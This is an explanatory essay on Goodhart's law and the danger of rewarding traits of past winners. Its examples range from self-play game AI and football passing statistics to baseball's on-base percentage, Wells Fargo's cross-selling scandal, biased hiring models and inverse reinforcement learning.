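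In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) dropped all trait-based rewards. Their program learned only from wins and losses in games against itself. It came first in all ten weekly rankings while it played publicly, and it beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. It won 22 of 23 games against zero v3 and lost the other because of a connection failure.

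The program still needed help to get its first wins, since an untrained program, which moves at random, rarely reaches a distant general. Straka and colleagues started training with the two generals only two to six cells apart and moved them further apart as the program improved. This helped the program explore, as human openings had helped AlphaStar, but without specifying how it should play. The team also had a simulator that could run more than 40 million game turns a second.

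Extra rewards sped up learning. In a smaller experiment, programs that received them led by 150 Elo points after 24 hours. After 48 hours the lead had fallen to 90 points, and the best program without extra rewards was ahead of two of the four that had them. The final program trained on about ten times as much play as those in the experiment. Straka and colleagues expect the advantage to keep shrinking with more training, though they did not run the comparison long enough to test this.

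Human examples remain valuable when a program has less time to explore. *Player-1* (2026) tested a model on 100 tasks in Minecraft, an open-ended building and survival game. The success rate was about 18 percent with training on demonstrations alone, 17 percent with reinforcement learning alone, and 52 percent with demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning. The demonstrations helped the model coordinate the game's controls, and it could then learn from its own attempts.

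Recorded games can also help a program explore without influencing its moves. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) start some training games in the middle, from situations that skilled players had reached. The program learns what to do from there by playing against itself. The players need not have had a good strategy, as long as their games covered a wide range of situations.

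This method can go wrong when players have hidden information. In poker, for example, if the recorded situations contain too many strong hands, the program will overestimate how often its opponents have them and fold too often. Lanier and colleagues greatly reduce this error by telling the program whether each game began normally or from a recording, and testing it only on normal games. They tried the method on small games with artificial data, so it is not yet clear how well it would work with StarCraft games played by humans.

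Sometimes resembling people is part of the desired outcome. Driving programs that learn only by playing against copies of themselves can develop effective habits that don't fit how humans drive. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) rewarded programs for reaching their destinations safely and used just 30 minutes of human driving data to keep their behaviour close to people's. The programs could coordinate with recorded human drivers they had not seen in training.

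## What happened when sports teams trained towards the statistics of winners?

A football coach who wants to know what wins has to study past matches, because clubs cannot play millions of matches against copies of themselves. Charles Reep, an accountant in the Royal Air Force, started doing this in 1950 with a notebook and his own shorthand. He eventually recorded more than 2,000 matches and advised clubs to pass less.

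*The Long and Direct Road* (Lyons, 2012) reports that Reep considered it a near-constant of football that about 80 percent of goals came from moves of three passes or fewer, and half from moves with one pass or none. *How One Man's Bad Math Helped Ruin Decades Of English Soccer* (Paine and Sykes) quotes a 1993 interview in which Reep said that a team that kept to "not more than three passes" would have a much higher chance of winning. A coach who followed this advice would reward players for a trait of successful attacks.

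### Most moves are short anyway

The 80 percent figure is the share of goals that came from short moves. A coach needs to know the share of short moves that lead to goals. In Reep's figures, about 91.5 percent of all moves had three passes or fewer. If 1,000 moves produce 10 goals (an invented scoring rate), then:

| | Moves | Goals | Goals per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes or fewer | 915 | 8 | 8.7 |
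| Four passes or more | 85 | 2 | 23.5 |

Longer moves produced goals about 2.7 times as often as short ones. Short moves were common among goals only because they were even more common among moves that didn't produce a goal.

In *Analysis of passing sequences, shots and goals in soccer* (2005), Hughes and Franks made this correction for two World Cups and found that longer sequences produced more goals per possession. The journalist Jonathan Wilson later used the argument against Reep in a history of tactics, quoted in Get Goalside's *Analytics is older than you think* (2021). But Hughes and Franks also found that direct play turned a larger share of shots into goals, and that neither approach had a clear advantage for the unsuccessful teams at the 1990 World Cup.

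The gap in scoring rate between possessions with more passes and those with fewer varies between leagues. *Passing and goal scoring characteristics in Australian A-League football* reports 13 goals per 1,000 possessions with five or more passes, and 6 per 1,000 with fewer. Laidig, in *Reep Revisited*, counted 264,862 possessions in Major League Soccer, the top North American league. Those with four or more passes produced about 17 goals per 1,000, and those with three or fewer about 15. The difference is small because possessions with no passes produced 75 goals per 1,000, compared with 11 for possessions with one to three passes. Laidig counts a rebound as the start of a new possession, so many of the possessions with no passes were probably loose balls in front of goal.

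### Short moves include failed long ones

Pollard (2019) defends Reep, with whom he had worked, in *Invalid Interpretation of Passing Sequence Data to Assess Team Performance in Football*. He argues that the length of a move does not measure direct play, the style Reep recommended, in which a team moves the ball quickly towards the opponents' goal. A team that wants to pass ten times but loses the ball after two passes has made a two-pass move. Most teams at the two World Cups were playing some form of possession football, yet fewer than 20 percent of their moves reached five passes.

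In an invented example, one team always tries to complete five passes before it attacks the goal. Each pass succeeds with probability 0.7, so 168 moves in 1,000 get that far. Of those, 6 percent end in a goal, which is about 10 goals per 1,000 moves. The other team hits a long ball forward straight away and scores from 15 moves in 1,000.

| | Moves | Goals | Goals per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
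| Passing team | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Direct team | 1,000 | 15 | 15 |
| All moves of four passes or fewer | 1,832 | 15 | 8 |
| All moves of five passes or more | 168 | 10 | 60 |

Long moves score about seven times as often as short ones, but the direct team scores 50 percent more goals than the passing team. The long moves are a selected group, like the bombers that returned, because the passing team's 832 failed attempts to build a long move all count as short moves.

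The critics were therefore right that Reep's 80 percent figure doesn't support short moves, but their own figures don't support possession football either. Pollard says that Reep never made this mistake and worked out his style by other means. That is hard to reconcile with the advice about three passes. It also conflicts with Reep's magazine articles of the 1960s, which, according to Get Goalside, implied that short moves were more effective because most goals came from them.

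### Reep's better evidence

Reep also compared different ways of moving the ball from midfield into the attacking third of the pitch. Pollard and Reep (1997), in *Measuring the effectiveness of playing strategies at soccer*, judged possessions by what they called yield:

yield = P(scoring) − P(conceding)

Pollard reports a yield of 23.1 goals per 1,000 approaches using a long forward pass, and 11.1 per 1,000 using only short passes. This is a much better comparison than counting passes, because it starts from a decision a team faces and includes the risk of conceding.

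Players do not choose between long and short passes at random. A midfielder is more likely to hit a long pass when a forward has space to run into, and a defence that has left that much space might well concede a goal whatever the midfielder did. The space is a confounder, and a coach who orders more long passes does not create more space.

Research on counterattacks suggests that the state of the defence matters a good deal. In *Effect of playing tactics on goal scoring in Norwegian professional soccer* (2010), counterattacks accounted for 52 percent of goals but only 41 percent of a comparison group of possessions, so they scored about 1.6 times as often as slower, more elaborate attacks. The researchers found that counterattacks had an advantage when the defence was out of position. *Styles of Play in Elite Development Soccer* (Smith, 2025) found a larger gap in Premier League 2, an English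 competition for young players, where 3.7 percent of counterattacks and 1.24 percent of elaborate possessions ended in a goal. Those rates are not adjusted for the fact that a team can only counterattack when it has just won the ball, often with opponents still upfield.

Epasinghege Dona and Swartz, in *A Causal Investigation of Pace of Play in Soccer*, tried to remove some of the confounding. Their tracking data recorded every player's position ten times a second in 237 matches of the 2019 Chinese Super League. They defined attacking pace as the distance a team moves the ball towards the opponents' goal per second of possession. They compared 15-minute spells in which the home team was faster than the visitors with spells in which it was slower. They matched the spells on how likely the home team was to be faster, given the time, the score and the pre-match betting odds.

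The home team took 0.73 more shots than the visitors in spells when it was faster, and 0.41 more when it was slower. The difference of 0.32 (standard error 0.10) would come to about two shots over a whole match.

*Analyzing pace-of-play in soccer using spatio-temporal event data*, which covers five European leagues and measures pace differently, found that weaker teams play faster, so a list of the best teams' traits would probably have included slower play instead.

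The Chinese result gives some support to attacking quickly, but less to hitting long balls. A pass adds to a team's pace only if it reaches a team-mate, so the measure includes the distance of successful long balls but not failed ones. Epasinghege Dona and Swartz also used only spells in which the score did not change, which leaves out attacks that ended in a goal. They measured pace and shots over the same 15 minutes, so some teams may have been fast because they were already dominating.

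### The clubs that took Reep's advice

Several clubs did well after consulting Reep. According to BBC's *Charles Reep*, Brentford had won 9 of 29 league matches before he became involved in 1951, and then won 9 of the last 13. Reep remembered 13 wins in the last 14. But Brentford had asked for help during a bad run, and teams often recover from those on their own. Wolverhampton Wanderers won the league in 1954 while Reep was advising them, but their manager, Stan Cullis, already believed in long balls.

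Sheffield Wednesday employed Reep for three seasons. According to Lyons, the club won the Second Division in 1956, came 14th in the First Division in 1957, and was relegated in last place in 1958. Reep blamed the failure on a key player who would not accept the system. He may have been right, but an account of his career that included only Brentford, Wolves and the promotion season would make the method look much more reliable.

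Neil Lanham, an analyst who extended Reep's methods, published figures for 15 teams that had all won promotion or led their table. Lyons quotes Lanham's belief that the figures could "pinpoint the measured difference that brought success". They cannot do that without figures for teams that played direct football and did not succeed.

Paine and Sykes blame Reep's error for changing English football for the worse. Get Goalside argues that this claim is greatly exaggerated, because many people in English football liked long balls before Reep supplied any numbers, and Liverpool won league titles and European Cups with a possession style in the 1970s and 1980s.

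### Why on-base percentage held up

Baseball has a better example of a statistic that teams could safely act on. On-base percentage is the share of a batter's turns that end with the batter safely on base:

OBP = (hits + walks + hit by pitch) ÷ (at-bats + walks + hit by pitch + sacrifice flies)

A walk is a free advance to first base after four bad pitches that the batter does not swing at. The traditional batting average does not count walks, and for a long time many of the people who hired players ignored them.

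Reaching base more often helps a team score because a team bats until it has made three outs, so a batter who avoids an out gives a team-mate another turn. If each batter reaches base with probability p, a team sends up 3/(1 − p) batters per inning on average, ignoring outs made while running between bases. Raising p from 0.320 to 0.340 increases the number of batters over nine innings from 39.7 to 40.9, which adds nearly 200 turns over a 162-game season. The team also has more runners on base during those turns.

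The Oakland Athletics became famous for cheaply hiring players who were good at getting on base. They won 103 games in 2002 with one of the smallest payrolls in the league, and Michael Lewis told their story in *Moneyball* (2003). On its own, this is another story that a writer chose because the performer had succeeded. Oakland also had three excellent young starting pitchers, whose contribution had nothing to do with hiring for on-base percentage.

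*An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis* (Hakes and Sauer, 2006) provides stronger evidence because it covers every major-league team, including the losers. It relates winning to on-base percentage and slugging percentage, the average number of bases a batter gains from hits per at-bat. A point of on-base percentage contributed roughly twice as much to winning as a point of slugging, but in the early 2000s teams paid players more for slugging. In 2004, the year after Lewis's book appeared, the salary premium for getting on base rose sharply and overtook the premium for slugging, although an estimate from a single season is imprecise.

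Once other teams were willing to pay for on-base percentage, Oakland could no longer buy it at a discount. But a runner on first base was worth as many runs as before, so getting on base still helped teams win. Oakland's loss was therefore different from the kind Goodhart described.

On-base percentage is hard to fake. If a player with a bonus for walks stopped swinging, pitchers would soon throw him strikes, he would make more outs, and his on-base percentage would fall. Oakland also relied heavily on hiring players who already got on base often, which is less risky than pushing a learner to show more of a trait than anyone ever has.

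### Possession as a target

Possession share, the percentage of time a team has the ball, is a much less reliable guide. Poli, Ravenel and Besson (2019), in *How important is ball possession in football*, examined 19,949 matches in 35 European leagues and found a clear link between possession and success, though possession had to be fairly high before it became a key factor. The link can be slight among the best clubs. UEFA's *EURO 2016 technical report 5* records 53 wins in the 2015/16 Champions League by the team with more possession and 43 by the team with less, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

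Good teams tend to keep the ball and also tend to win, so possession and winning would be correlated even if possession had no effect. Pollard reports that *The possession game*, a study of European and international football from 2007 to 2010, allowed for team quality and home advantage and found that the effect of more possession was "consistently negative". Falling behind can itself raise a team's possession, because opponents often drop back to protect their lead, so this finding does not show that giving the ball away helps.

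If a coach rewarded possession, players could also easily earn the reward without threatening the other team, because defenders can pass to one another near their own goal for minutes at a time.

There is little evidence that possession became a worse sign of quality once clubs began to aim for it, because none of these studies compares the link between possession and quality before and after possession became fashionable. English clubs have recently been passing less and playing more long balls. According to Premier League's *What are the biggest trends from 2025/26 so far*, completed passes reached a record 780 per match in 2023/24 and were down to 713 early in the 2025/26 season. Premier League's *Long balls, long throws* reports a rise in long balls from 93.4 to 99.7 per match at the start of the same season. Coaches may have changed tactics because possession stopped working, because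 opponents learned to defend against it, or because they were copying each other.

### Scoring a pass by what it changes

Counting passes treats a pass between two defenders the same as one that puts a striker through on goal. Szczepański and McHale point out in *Beyond completion rate* that pass completion rate ignores how difficult each pass was, which depends partly on team-mates, opponents and the pressure on the passer. A midfielder paid by completion rate would have good reason to avoid difficult passes.

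Action-value models instead give each action credit for how much it improves the team's prospects. Yield was an early step towards them, and Soccermetrics' *Quantifying strategy effectiveness in football* describes how Szczepański extended it from whole possessions to single actions. One well-known model is VAEP (Valuing Actions by Estimating Probabilities), which Decroos, Bransen and colleagues introduced in *Actions Speak Louder than Goals* (2019). It estimates the chances that a team will score and concede within the next ten actions, and does this before and after each action:

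value = change in P(scoring) − change in P(conceding)

Expected possession value models are similar, but estimate how the current possession will end. Some use the positions of all 22 players.

Suppose a midfielder can pass sideways or try a through ball. (The numbers are invented.) The sideways pass succeeds 95 percent of the time and adds 0.002 to the team's prospects, but costs 0.02 if it fails. The through ball succeeds only 30 percent of the time, adds 0.05 if it does, and costs 0.01 otherwise. On average the sideways pass is worth

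0.95 × 0.002 − 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0009

and the through ball is worth

0.30 × 0.05 − 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.008

Completion rate rewards the sideways pass over the through ball, but the through ball is worth about nine times as much. An action-value model also gives little reward for passing back and forth. As long as a team keeps the ball, the values of its actions add up to the overall change in its prospects, so a move that finishes where it began has a total value of roughly zero.

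The estimates still come from recorded matches, so they can be confounded. Suppose strong teams score from 8 percent of their attacks and weak teams from 4 percent, whether the ball is in the centre or out wide. Strong teams make three quarters of the attacks through the centre and one quarter of those out wide. A model that does not account for team strength will estimate a 7 percent chance of scoring from the centre and 5 percent from the wing. It will then credit every pass from the wing to the centre with 2 percentage points, although the pass does not change either team's chance of scoring.

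Adding team strength to the model would fix that example, but adjusting for what the player saw is harder. A model that uses only the ball's location has no information about whether a striker had started running or a defender had slipped, and players tend to attempt a pass when they can see that it will work. Recorded through balls may therefore be worth more on average than the extra ones players would attempt if a coach rewarded through balls.

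In *Framing Causal Questions in Sports Analytics*, Alam, Moodie and colleagues (2025) estimate how crosses, which are passes from the wing into the area in front of goal, affect the chance of a shot. Using nearly all the matches from the 2019 Chinese Super League season, they matched plays with a cross to plays without one in which a cross had been about equally likely. Crossing raised the chance of a shot by 3.3 percentage points across all the plays they studied, and by 3.5 points in the plays where players had chosen to cross.

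The overall effect averages the effect in plays with a cross and the effect in plays without one. If these estimates are right, a cross would have helped almost as much in the plays where players chose something else. Alam and colleagues attribute the similarity to the large overlap between the situations where players crossed and those where they did not. In a simulation with severe confounding and little overlap, they found that the two effects differed greatly.

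The matching can only adjust for circumstances that someone recorded, and the estimates are for shots rather than goals. They also come from matches in which defenders did not know whether a cross was coming. If a coach paid wingers for every cross, opponents would soon notice and move more defenders in front of goal.

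## What happens when companies turn the habits of their best customers, staff or rivals into KPIs?

In the American bank Wells Fargo's annual report, *Measuring the Next Stage of Success* (2003), chief executive Dick Kovacevich cited *Moneyball*, a book about baseball's success with on-base percentage, and wrote that banks had also been measuring the wrong things. They had traditionally looked at total assets and return on assets. Kovacevich preferred revenue growth and the number of products each customer had with the bank, counting a checking account, a debit card and a mortgage as three products.

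Wells Fargo made products per customer one of its main key performance indicators (KPIs), the figures a business uses to direct and pay its staff. Thirteen years later, regulators fined the bank because its employees had opened accounts that customers had not asked for.

### Why customers with many products looked valuable

Wells Fargo had already argued in its *1998 Annual Report* (1998) that when customers buy more products, they get a better deal and become more loyal, the bank learns more about them, and shareholders earn a higher return. It therefore expected to sell every customer at least one more product every year. By 2003 it was treating products per customer as a measure of both satisfaction and profitability, and it reported that 80 percent of its growth came from selling more to existing customers.

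*The “King of Cross-Sell” and the Race to Eight* (Tanglis, 2016) collected the figures from the bank's reports. The average household had 3.2 products in 1998 and 6.27 by mid-2016. The goal was eight, and the bank's 2010 report explained that eight rhymed with "great".

Customers who hold several products with one bank may well stay longer, because moving a mortgage, a salary account and three cards is a nuisance. But wealthier households need more financial products and are also more profitable to a bank, so wealth confounds the link between product count and profit. Satisfaction can also lead customers to buy more products, in which case selling someone another product will not make them satisfied.

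In an invented example, a bank has 1,000 wealthy households that each hold eight products and bring in $900 of profit a year, and 1,000 poorer households that each hold three products and bring in $150. A straight line through these figures rises by $150 for each additional product. If staff open an unused savings account for each poorer household, the line predicts $150,000 of extra annual profit, but the bank earns nothing more and has to pay to run 1,000 empty accounts.

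A bank could test whether extra products make households more profitable by offering one to randomly chosen households and comparing the total profit it earns from them a few years later with what it earns from households that did not get the offer.

### From an average to a quota

Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the independent directors of its board, describes how sales goals reached the bank's branches. Leaders of the retail division, the Community Bank, set goals that generally required significant growth each year. They passed these down to regions and then branches, and ranked managers against one another in frequent reports. People in the division called the goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them.

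Bonuses depended partly on sales. In early 2012, a banker could earn a quarterly bonus of $250 for making about nine qualifying sales a day, or $800 for making 13. Many employees also believed they would lose their jobs if they missed their goals.

One sign of the effect is that the share of new checking and savings accounts that received more than a trivial amount of money fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012. It then exceeded 95 percent by 2016, after the bank had eased its goals and tightened its controls. Many other things changed over those years, but the same pattern appears within each year from 2008. Bankers had higher daily targets in January, and the January share was always below that year's monthly average.

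Wells Fargo tried to reward better sales, and employees found ways around the new conditions. The US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* gives several examples in facts that the bank admitted in 2020. When a new account counted only if it contained money, employees moved money into it from the customer's other accounts, often without consent. When a bill-payment service counted only after a payment, they encouraged customers to make token ones. The bank also rewarded employees for opening online profiles, which required an active debit card, so they invented PINs for unauthorised cards.

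Fake sales also made later goals harder to reach. Managers set each year's goals by adding growth to past sales, and rarely accounted for how many of those sales were improper.

The bank also copied its own best performers. The head of the Arizona region took it from last to first in the sales rankings within two years. The retail division had her present her methods at a leadership conference in 2010 and sent other regional leaders to study them. Witnesses in the directors' investigation said she used good management techniques as well as intense pressure, and that she or some of her subordinates encouraged bankers to sell customers duplicate accounts they did not need. An analysis of accounts opened from May 2011 to July 2015 counted those that employees might have funded with customers' own money, and only California had more of them than Arizona. Anyone studying Arizona for the traits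 of a successful region would have had trouble separating the good management from the inflated sales.

### What the bank paid

The CFPB (2016), the American consumer finance regulator, reported that employees had opened more than two million accounts that customers might not have authorised. These figures come from the official investigations and from Tanglis's summary of them:

| | |
|---|---|
| Deposit accounts possibly opened without authorisation | 1,534,280 |
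| Credit card applications possibly made without authorisation | 565,443 |
| Employees referred for investigation, 2011–2016 | more than 23,000 |
| Employees dismissed, 2011–2016 | more than 5,300 |
| Penalties in 2016 | $185 million |
| Settlement in 2020 | $3 billion |
| Senior leaders' pay cancelled, reduced or taken back | more than $180 million |

The account figures are the bank's own estimates of how many accounts might have been improper. Nearly all the employees who were dismissed or resigned worked in branches. The bank ended its product sales goals in 2016. The Federal Reserve capped the bank's total assets in 2018 and did not lift the cap until June 2025, according to Wells Fargo's *2025 Annual Report* (2025).

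### Would honest selling have worked?

Mistaking the trait for a cause of profit was a separate error from putting staff under pressure. A bank with honest employees could still have sold people accounts they did not need. Wells Fargo employees also persuaded customers to agree to accounts they were unlikely to use. According to the US Department of Justice, leaders of the retail division later recognised that up to 10 percent of the products in the published average had been unused for a year.

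In 2013 Wells Fargo's average rose by 0.11 products per household, which the bank announced as a record. Of that increase, 0.04 came from including a type of account the bank hadn't counted before, and the rest came from growth in accounts that had been inactive for at least a year. The fake accounts also earned little. The CFPB found that the 1.5 million suspect deposit accounts had brought in about $2 million in fees, or about $1.30 each.

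These figures show that the bank could raise products per customer without raising profit much. A customer who wanted a fifth product may still have become more profitable after buying it.

The sales pressure would have been dangerous even if every genuine sale had raised profit, because a banker who couldn't find a willing customer could still forge a signature. The directors blamed the sales culture and the way the bank managed performance. Sales pressure was the most common reason employees gave for breaking the rules. They cited bonuses less often, so smaller bonuses alone would probably not have solved the problem.

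Carrie Tolstedt, who later ran the whole retail division, understood the risk that Goodhart's law describes. In 2004 she warned in an email that a bank that looked at one metric alone was "asking for low value, unfunded bad cross sell". The directors concluded that she did not follow her own advice.

### How many companies test the link?

Other companies have relied on a plausible link, as Wells Fargo did. Harvard Business Review's *The True Measures of Success* (2012) describes a fast-food chain whose executives assumed staff turnover was the key to its results. Statistical analysis pointed to turnover among restaurant managers instead. Even that link could partly be reverse causation, because managers may be quicker to leave a restaurant that is doing badly.

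*Coming Up Short on Nonfinancial Performance Measurement* (2003), by the accounting researchers Christopher Ittner and David Larcker, examines how companies use measures such as customer loyalty and employee satisfaction. It draws on their research in more than 60 companies and a survey of 297 senior executives. Martin, summarizing the article, reports that fewer than 30 percent of the surveyed companies had developed a causal model, a map of how each measure was supposed to lead to financial results. Only 21 percent of the companies with a model had tested the links, which would be about 6 percent of all those surveyed.

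Martin also says that 23 percent of the companies built and verified a causal model. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but by either one, fewer than a quarter of the companies had done both.

Some companies looked at their data and found they had taken a sensible goal too far. One set a target of 100 percent customer satisfaction, then discovered that completely satisfied customers spent no more than those who were 80 percent satisfied. A home finance company had nearly 300 measures on its executives' dashboard.

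According to Martin's summary, companies that built and verified causal models had a return on assets 2.95 percent higher than companies without them, and a return on equity 5.14 percent higher. But testing one's measures is itself a trait of successful companies, and may not be what makes them successful. Profitable firms can more easily afford analysts, and well-managed firms may both test their measures and earn more for other reasons. *Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms* (Ittner, Larcker and Randall, 2003), by the same researchers, found that causal modelling was associated with greater satisfaction with a firm's measurement system, but had almost no association with economic performance.

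### Seven friends in ten days

Internet companies often base their targets on the early habits of users who stay. In a 2013 talk, Chamath Palihapitiya, who had led Facebook's growth team, said the team's most important discovery was that it needed to get each new user to seven friends in ten days.

An analyst usually finds such a rule by comparing the first few days of users who stayed with those of users who left, and choosing the cut-off that best separates them. The company has records of the people who left, so the analyst isn't studying only the winners. But the search will produce a cut-off even if retention rises smoothly with every friend. And people who join because their friends already use the site will find seven friends quickly, but would probably have stayed without any help from the growth team.

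The period over which a habit is counted matters too. Slack, a workplace messaging service, reported in 2015 that 93 percent of teams that had ever exchanged 2,000 messages were still using it. A team that sends 20 messages a day must already have lasted 100 days to be counted. Facebook's ten-day limit largely avoids this problem.

To test the rule, a company could show extra friend suggestions to a random half of its new users. In an invented example, 40 percent of users normally reach seven friends in ten days, and 80 percent of those users stay, compared with 30 percent of the others, so 50 percent stay overall. Suppose the suggestions raise the share who reach seven friends to 50 percent. If having seven friends causes the whole difference in retention, 55 percent of the users who saw the suggestions should stay. If the difference is entirely due to how keen users already were, the figure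 should remain at 50 percent. With about 800 users in each group, a five-point difference would be two standard errors above zero.

A positive result would justify the suggestions, but it would not show that seven is a threshold. To test that, the company would have to vary how many friends people gained and check whether the seventh made more difference than the sixth or eighth. It would also have to follow users long enough to see whether adding friends they barely knew made the site less interesting to them.

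Facebook does not appear to have published such an experiment, although it may have run one privately. Social networks can do this kind of research. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar et al., 2022) analysed experiments in which LinkedIn, a professional network, randomly varied its suggestions of new contacts to more than 20 million people. Moderately weak ties helped people move to new jobs the most, and ties weaker than that helped less. A target that counted only contacts would not distinguish between these ties.

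### Hiring people who resemble past staff

A company that wants better staff can train a program on the records of people it has hired. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had tried something similar from 2014, with a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars based on patterns in résumés from the previous ten years. Most of those résumés came from men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

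Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to those terms, but could not rule out other forms of discrimination. The tool also gave little weight to skills that were common among applicants, such as writing code. Like height in the NBA, a skill can be essential and still do little to separate one candidate from another. The tool favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on men's résumés, and often recommended unqualified people. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017 and said that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

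Removing the bias against women would not have supplied data on how rejected applicants would have performed, because a company learns how well people perform only if it hires them. If it rarely hired people from a particular background, a program trained on its records is unlikely to recommend them, and the company continues to learn little about them.

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested a remedy using recruitment data from a large American company. One program chose applicants who resembled those who had done well in the past. Another gave extra credit to applicants whose chances were uncertain, so that the company would learn about them. Both programs' picks were more likely to be hired after an interview than those of the company's screeners. The first program chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants, while the second increased diversity. The researchers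 judged quality mainly by whether interviewers hired the applicant, which is weaker evidence than later job performance.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, report better evidence for a different use of AI in hiring, which is to interview applicants. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI system, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by AI received 12 percent more job offers, and 17 percent more of them were still in the job after a month. The AI gathered information rather than ranking applicants, so the experiment is little help in judging programs that rank them by their likeness to past staff. But it shows that an employer can test a hiring tool against what happens after people start work.

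### How the excellent companies did afterwards

*In Search of Excellence* (1982), by Tom Peters and Robert Waterman, described eight traits of 43 admired American companies for managers to copy. Within two years, *Business Week* reported that about a third of the companies were in difficulty. Phil Rosenzweig calculated in *The Halo Effect* (2007) that only about a third of those that were publicly traded beat the stock market in the five years after Peters and Waterman studied them.

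Jim Collins was more careful in *Good to Great*, because he compared his 11 companies with similar firms that had done less well, which deals with some of the distortion Denrell described. But Resnick and Smunt found in *From Good to Great to...* (2008) that only one of the 11 kept up its superior stock market performance by Collins's own measure. Circuit City, an electronics retailer on the list, went bankrupt in 2008, and the government took control of Fannie Mae, a mortgage company, the same year. Wells Fargo was also on the list, though Collins chose it for its results before it merged with Norwest, the bank where Kovacevich had developed cross-selling.

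Most such companies would have done less well later anyway because of regression to the mean, so these later results do not prove that the traits were useless. If returns in two periods have a correlation of 0.2, companies that were 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in the first should average only 0.5 above it in the second.

What Rosenzweig calls the halo effect is a more direct reason to distrust the lists. People who know that a company is successful tend to describe its leaders as visionary and its culture as strong. Barry Staw demonstrated this in a 1975 experiment. He asked groups of students to estimate a company's future sales and earnings, then told some groups, chosen at random, that they had done well and others that they had done badly. Members of the supposedly successful groups remembered more cohesion, better communication and more motivation. Interviews and press articles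 about great companies probably contain the same error, so some of the traits in these books may reflect how success changed people's memories.

### When copying well-run firms worked

Research on management practices avoids much of this. In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Bloom and Van Reenen scored 732 manufacturing firms on 18 practices, such as tracking performance and setting targets. The managers did not know the interviewers were scoring them, and the interviewers did not know the firms' financial results. Firms with higher scores were more productive. This was still a correlation, but the halo effect could not easily explain it.

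*Does Management Matter?* (2013), a randomised trial by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, then tested whether such practices cause better results at large textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month examining 20 plants and recommending improvements. In 14 of those plants, belonging to firms chosen at random, they stayed another four months to help introduce 38 practices standard in well-run factories. These included recording why machines broke down, analysing defects daily and tracking yarn stocks.

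The 14 plants increased the share of the practices they used by about 38 percentage points, compared with 12 in the six control plants. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year, through better quality, greater efficiency and smaller inventories. The researchers estimated that annual profit rose by about $300,000 per plant. Within three years, the firms that had received the full help had opened more plants.

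The researchers returned to the plants about nine years after the trial and reported the results in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors were short of time. But they still used significantly more of the practices than the control plants did, and many practices had spread to the same firms' other plants.

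Twenty plants is a small sample, although the researchers collected weekly data from each and used statistical tests suited to small numbers. Only 17 of the 66 firms they approached took part, and those firms may have been unusually willing to change. The consultants introduced the practices as a package, so the trial cannot show which of the 38 mattered or whether some work only alongside others. The plants also received free consulting that would normally have cost about $250,000 each, so the result is a poor guide to what a firm could achieve with a checklist alone.

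The trial is still much better evidence than the books offer. The researchers chose the practices before they knew which plants would improve, and they randomly chose which plants received the full help. A plant that adopted the practices and did badly would have stayed in the data.

The firms' owners kept the profits and received no reward for using the practices, so they had an incentive to drop any practice that did not raise profits. If they had paid each plant manager a bonus for the number of practices in place, a manager could have earned it by holding the daily meeting about defects and filling in the breakdown log, without repairing any looms.

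## Can the experts' goal be inferred from what they do?

The owners of the Indian textile plants could judge each practice by whether it raised profits. Many goals are harder to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well. Such a function would have to weigh speed, following distance, pedestrians and many other factors.

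Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the experts' driving and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour is best. IRL is useful because a goal can stay the same when the right behaviour changes. For example, a driver who wants to arrive safely slows down on ice, but a program rewarded for driving at the experts' usual speed keeps to that speed.

### Which rewards fit the behaviour?

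Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Suppose each state pays a reward R, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number below 1. Let P_a be the table of probabilities that action a leads from each state to each other state, and P_π the same table for the expert's own actions. If the expert carries on as before, the long-run value of each state is

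V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)V ≥ 0

In every state, the next state after the expert's action must be, on average, at least as valuable as the next state after any other action. These conditions are linear in R, so a computer can easily check a candidate reward or search for one that fits.

A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes V zero and every condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. All actions are then equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward that makes the expert's policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the zero reward, but under the expert's real goal the alternatives may not be that much worse.

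### One route, two goals

Other wrong rewards are more plausible. This example adapts one from *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), with invented numbers. On a three-by-three grid, home is the top-left corner, a café is directly below it, and an office is below the café. At each step, a walker moves to a neighbouring square or stays put, and collects the reward of the square they end up on. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

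A designer watches an expert walk from home through the café to the office and stay there. Perhaps only the office gives a reward, at 10 points a step, or perhaps the café also gives 9. Then someone builds a wall between the café and the office, which lengthens the shortest walk from home to the office from two steps to four.

| Total reward, starting from home | Go through the café to the office | Stop at the café |
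|---|---|---|
| No wall, only the office pays | 90 | 0 |
| No wall, the café pays too | 99 | 90 |
| Wall, only the office pays | 72.9 | 0 |
| Wall, the café pays too | 81.9 | 90 |

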